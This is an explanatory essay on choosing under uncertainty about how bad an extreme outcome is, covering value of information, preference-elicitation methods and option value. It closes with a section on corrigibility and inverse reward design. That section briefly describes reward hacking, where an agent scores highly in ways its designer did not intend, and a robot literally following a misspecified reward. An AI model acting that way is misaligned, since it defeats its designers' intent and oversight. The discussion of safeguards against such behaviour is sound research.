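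The decision-maker might try to fill in the missing probabilities by favouring no possibility over another. Carr examines a proposal of this type in her work on how to measure the value of having beliefs, and notes that there may be no unique way of being maximally unopinionated. The decision-maker has the same problem with u(X). Suppose she is sure that it lies between −1 and −1,000,000, with good again at 100 and bad at 0. If she spreads her probability evenly over those values, u(X) averages about −500,000 and she should choose A. She could instead consider a harm of 1 unit as a fraction of X's badness, which lies between one millionth and 1. If she spreads her probability evenly over those fractions, u(X) averages about −13.8 and she should choose B.

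Carr also considers keeping every complete set of probabilities that agrees with the partial one, and warns that this makes a great many things incomparable. The decision-maker could do the same if she thought the extreme hypothesis had a probability between 1 and 10 percent but couldn't narrow it further. With her ordinary outcomes fixed, B's lead over A would range from 19.8 to −70.19, so the unanimity rule would again not rank them.

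## Find out more, or stay where your values give answers

If the choice between A and B can wait, the decision-maker can try to improve the probabilities she puts on u(X) by thinking about the specks for longer, talking to people who disagree with her, or testing her judgments one at a time. She can decide whether to do this by first working out how much an answer would be worth to her.

### What an answer is worth

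Suppose again that she gives a probability of 90 percent to u(X) being −100 and 10 percent to its being −1,000,000. If she has to choose now, she takes A, which is worth 60. If she could first learn which number is right, she would choose like this:

| What she learns | Probability | Better act | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(X) = −100 | 0.9 | B | 89.8 |
| u(X) = −1,000,000 | 0.1 | A | 60 |

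Before she learns the answer, this prospect is worth 0.9 · 89.8 + 0.1 · 60 = 86.82. The answer is therefore worth 26.82 to her, which decision theorists call the value of information. If finding out would cost more than that in delay and effort, she should choose A at once. (These figures keep good at 100 and bad at 0 on both hypotheses. If she fixed the distance from bad to X instead, the answer would be worth only about 0.01.)

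An answer is worth most when she is close to switching between A and B. If she gave the extreme hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, she would choose B now, and the answer would be worth 9.7. At about 3 percent, where she would switch to A, it would be worth 28.9. At 50 percent it would be worth 14.9, because half the time it would only confirm her choice of A.

Real inquiries are less reliable than this. Suppose a month's thought would lead her to the correct hypothesis 90 percent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If she concluded that X was mild, the extreme hypothesis would still have a probability of 1.2 percent, which is low enough for her to choose B. The month would be worth about 14.4. If her thinking were right only 70 percent of the time, the same conclusion would leave the extreme hypothesis with a probability of 4.5 percent. She would choose A whatever she concluded,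 so the month would be worth nothing.

Learning X's value before choosing also helps in two cases where averaging failed. In the first, the possible values were −2, −4, −8 and so on, each half as likely as the one before. If she could learn the value, she would take B unless X was worse than −29,900, and her prospect would be worth about 89.9. In the second, X had an 80 percent chance of being worth −100, a 10 percent chance of being worth −1,000,000 and a 10 percent chance of having no value at all. She could plan to look for an answer, take B only if she found that X was worth −100, and otherwise take A. If the inquiry is reliable, that plan is worth 0.8 · 89.8 + 0.2 · 60 = 83.84. Every term in this sum has a value because she never risks X without knowing how bad it is.

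### When more thought gives no answer

This plan requires her to notice if the inquiry has failed. If X is incomparable with the alternatives, or the matter is indeterminate, there is no number to find, and the only sign may be that her range stops narrowing. So she should decide in advance how long to keep looking.

Reflection that changes her values is harder to deal with. In the calculation, her conclusion depended on how bad X is. Suppose instead that she would spend the month with a persuasive friend who thinks nobody should worry about dust specks, and would come away believing that X is worth −100 whatever its true value. She would then confidently choose B. By her present estimate B is worth −10.19, so the month would leave her 70.19 worse off than choosing A today, though by her later estimate it would leave her 29.8 better off.

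Before she starts, she can ask what would lead the process to the opposite conclusion. If the friend would persuade her no matter what, her new opinion is no evidence about X. She can also work through the question twice, starting once with the case for adding up harms and once with the case for a ceiling. If she reaches the same answer both times, the order of the arguments probably didn't produce it.

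A person might welcome some changes in her values, such as becoming more compassionate or coming to care a great deal about her child. But she is then choosing what to value, and the value of information doesn't measure whether that choice is good.

### Choose the next question

If there is a value to find, well-chosen questions can find it sooner. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, describe a way of choosing them for a person whose utility for money is unknown to the questioner. All the outcomes lie between a fixed worst and a fixed best, which could be $0 and $1,000, with utilities of 0 and 1. More money is never worse, each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and there is a known limit on how steep the curve can be. The questioner then proceeds as follows:

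1. For every sum of money, find the lowest and highest utilities that fit the person's answers so far.
2. Pick the sum for which these are furthest apart.
3. Offer a choice between that sum for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 or nothing. Set the chance of winning halfway between the lowest and highest utilities.
4. If the person takes the sum, its utility is at least as high as that chance. If the person takes the gamble, it is no higher. Either answer removes half the range at that sum.
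5. Repeat until the ranges are narrow enough or the person has had enough.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the steepness limit is ten times the average slope, so the utility of $100 could at first be anything from 0.1 to 1. No other sum has a wider range. The first question therefore offers $100 or a 55 percent chance of $1,000. The person's true utility for $100 is about 0.61. Following the rule for two more questions gives:

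| Sum for certain | Chance of $1,000 | The person takes | Utility of that sum is now between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 55 percent | The sum | 0.55 and 1 |
| $100 | 77.5 percent | The gamble | 0.55 and 0.775 |
| $129 | 78 percent | The gamble | 0.56 and 0.78 |

An older method picks the sum at random. In the same example, it picks $700, whose utility was already known to be between 0.7 and 1, so you learn much less from the answer.

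Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated investor. Every four weeks a program put a question to the investor and chose a portfolio of five US funds and cash, using market data from 2020 to 2023. They measured how far its weekly returns were from those of the portfolio that the investor's true utility function would have selected. The square roots of their mean squared errors, in percentage points, are:

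| Questions answered | Widest range | Random sum | Polyhedral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 22 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Eleven questions chosen by the widest range did slightly better than 44 chosen by any other method in the test. But the simulated investor fitted all the method's assumptions and never made a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can permanently exclude the true utility function. If the person in the example had carelessly taken the first gamble, the questioner would have put the utility of $100 at 0.55 or less, and no later answer could have corrected this. Chen and colleagues also prove that error-free answers eventually single out the true function. But with the same steepness limit, it takes about 4,400 questions to guarantee that every remaining function differs from it by less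 than 0.1 everywhere.

The polyhedral method in the last column comes from market research, where it is used to estimate how much a customer values each feature that a product can have or lack. The possible sets of values form a many-sided region. The researcher finds the region's longest axis and offers two products, each designed to appeal to a customer whose values lie at one end of it. The customer's choice rules out part of the region. Zhang and colleagues adapted this to curved utility functions by approximating the curve with straight pieces and treating the rise along each piece as an unknown value. Their version assumes only that more is never worse, so it suits a questioner who knows little about the curve's shape. Chen and colleagues' comparison didn't test it in that situation, and the method's results depended heavily on where the first pieces met. The table shows its results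 from the better of two starting points.

All these methods assume that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends the polyhedral approach to people who don't. This could matter for X, because the decision-maker's break-even test used a gamble with a one in 300 chance of X. If she treats that chance as one in 100, her indifference between the gamble and the bad outcome means that u(X) is −9,900 rather than −29,900.

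### Questions about smaller crowds

In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 21 questions about randomly chosen gambles did not rule out the highest possible utility curve. That curve reaches a utility of 1 at $100 and stays flat, so questions that compare only sums above $100 can't rule it out.

Questions about familiar numbers of specks have a similar limitation, because the extensions with and without ceilings are almost identical up to a million specks. She could try to include X by using a scale from no specks to 3^^^3, but a ceiling of 10,000 makes the curve rise almost entirely at the very start of that scale. To allow for a curve that steep, she would have to set the steepness limit to at least 3^^^3 divided by 100 million. The number of questions in the guarantee grows at least in proportion to that limit.

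She can get further by asking only what she needs to know to choose between A and B. Suppose she considers a gamble with one chance in 300 that a billion people, about one in eight of those alive today, each get a speck, and the good outcome otherwise. If she prefers the bad outcome for certain to this gamble, her value for a billion specks is below −29,900. X is worse still, so she should choose A.

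If she prefers the gamble, though, she has learned little about X. Her answer fits both a ceiling of 25,000, where she should choose B, and one of 40,000, where she should choose A. Asking about ten billion specks would separate these two ceilings, but not ceilings of 29,000 and 29,901. From judgments about manageable crowds alone, she can learn that X is bad enough for A, but not that it is mild enough for B.

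### Keep the choice open

If she can't get an answer before she has to act, she may still be able to choose an action that lets her use one later. Suppose the extreme hypothesis has a probability of 2.5 percent. B is then worth 64.8, so she should prefer it to A if she has to choose permanently now. But suppose she can start with A and switch to B next month without losing any value, whereas she can't undo B. She also has a one in four chance of learning u(X) during the month. She should start with A, stay with it if she learns that X is terrible, and otherwise switch to B. This plan is worth about 70.9.

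The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what she might learn. If B and A are incomparable and no new fact will change that, waiting only postpones the difficulty. Some options also expire. A person who waits until she is sure how good parenthood would be may become too old to have a child.

Without probabilities, the case for waiting is weaker. If waiting doesn't reduce her utility, then waiting and taking B only if X turns out to be mild enough is at least as good as choosing A now on every utility function in her set. If waiting reduces her utility by even 1 unit, choosing A now is better on the functions that make X terrible, because she would lose that unit and then choose A anyway. The unanimity rule then doesn't rank either option above the other.

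### Avoid outcomes you cannot value

She can also manage without an answer by choosing A, which avoids X. Outside the example, though, a strict rule against any chance of an outcome she can't value would forbid almost every act, including both carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home.

If she instead always chose the act with the smallest chance of an unvalued outcome, tiny differences in that chance would decide everything she did, just as tiny differences in the chance of torture do on the lexical view.

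A workable rule has to allow small differences in the chance of X. She might accept any act whose chance of X is at most one in a million higher than that of the safest alternative, then choose among the acceptable acts by comparing their ordinary outcomes. Her decision about the umbrella would then depend on the rain, and she would reject B because its extra chance of X is one in a thousand.

No single value for X fits the tolerance. She would accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of X for a gain of 0.01, which makes sense only if u(X) is above about −10,000. She would also refuse an extra two-in-a-million chance for a gain of 100, which makes sense only if u(X) is below about −50 million. She could be consistent if she made the tolerance depend on the gain, but then she would in effect have assigned X a value.

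The tolerance also has to account for small risks adding up. If she expects to make ten thousand such choices and wants the total chance of X below one in a thousand, each choice can carry only about a one-in-ten-million chance of X.

Avoidance makes most sense for outcomes that she knows are bad and can't reverse, and less sense for an outcome whose value she doesn't know but which might be good. Someone who avoided everything she couldn't yet value would never try Vegemite or take a job abroad, and she would miss the experiences from which she could have learned how much she values them.

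### Systems that meet situations their designers did not foresee

In a comment on *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Vladimir Nesov suggested that people gradually widen the range of decisions they can make sensibly. He thought an AI system should stay within that range, and considered this part of corrigibility, which broadly means that a system lets people correct it. He also discussed defining human goals indirectly, as whatever people would conclude after far more thought than they could ever manage, and having an AI predict the conclusion. But an AI that could make this prediction might be able to achieve the same purpose without it.

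Nesov wasn't sure whether making a system more capable would widen the range of reasonable decisions or only improve its decisions within that range. The specks example supports his doubt, because more computing power would help the decision-maker add up harms but not decide whether harms can be added. To stay within the range, a system would also have to recognise where the range ends, which is hard if human values give noisy answers beyond that point instead of none.

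Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a more specific method. A designer gives an artificial agent a reward function, which scores what happens, and normally the agent maximises that score wherever it goes. Under their proposal, it treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the central assumption, which is that designers tend to choose a stated reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

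P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true, training environment) · P(true)

where "true" is a possible true reward function and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a robot trains on grass and dirt. Each square of dirt scores −1, and water scores 0 because the designer never thought about it. The robot later has to choose between ten squares of dirt and a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of water. Taken literally, the stated reward gives the shortcut −2 and the long way −10, so the robot goes through the water. But there was no water in training, so any number for water would have led to the same behaviour there. The 0 is therefore no evidence of what water is worth, and the robot should go back to its prior probabilities. If these give a 10 percent chance that water is worth −50 and a 90 percent chance that it is worth 0, the shortcut averages −7, which is still better than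 −10. But the shortcut could score −52, so a robot that guards against the worst case goes the long way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning. They reported that the combination can help reduce harmful side effects of a badly specified reward and reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the agent can then ask the user about the situations where it is most uncertain.

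*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later compared two kinds of caution. It shows the paths an agent takes if it plans for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, or if it subtracts a penalty for the variance in its estimates. The sampling method can miss unlikely dangers. If one reward function in ten makes water terrible, 100 samples will almost certainly include one that does. If only one in a thousand does, about nine times out of ten the samples will include none, and the agent will plan as if water were harmless.

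The same work describes a 2018 method by Shah and others, in which an agent infers what people want from the state in which they have left the world. If walkers have worn a path around a flower bed, they probably don't want anyone to step on the flowers. An agent could use such clues when its designer has given no instructions, but people have left no traces of how they would treat 3^^^3 specks.

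Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer knows the true reward implicitly, even if she wrote it down badly. This is reasonable for water, because she can tell the robot what she thinks of it. But if the decision-maker were the designer and the robot asked about X, she might say −900 one day and −100 the next. The robot would have no better estimate than hers, so it would need its own tolerance for outcomes that neither of them can value.
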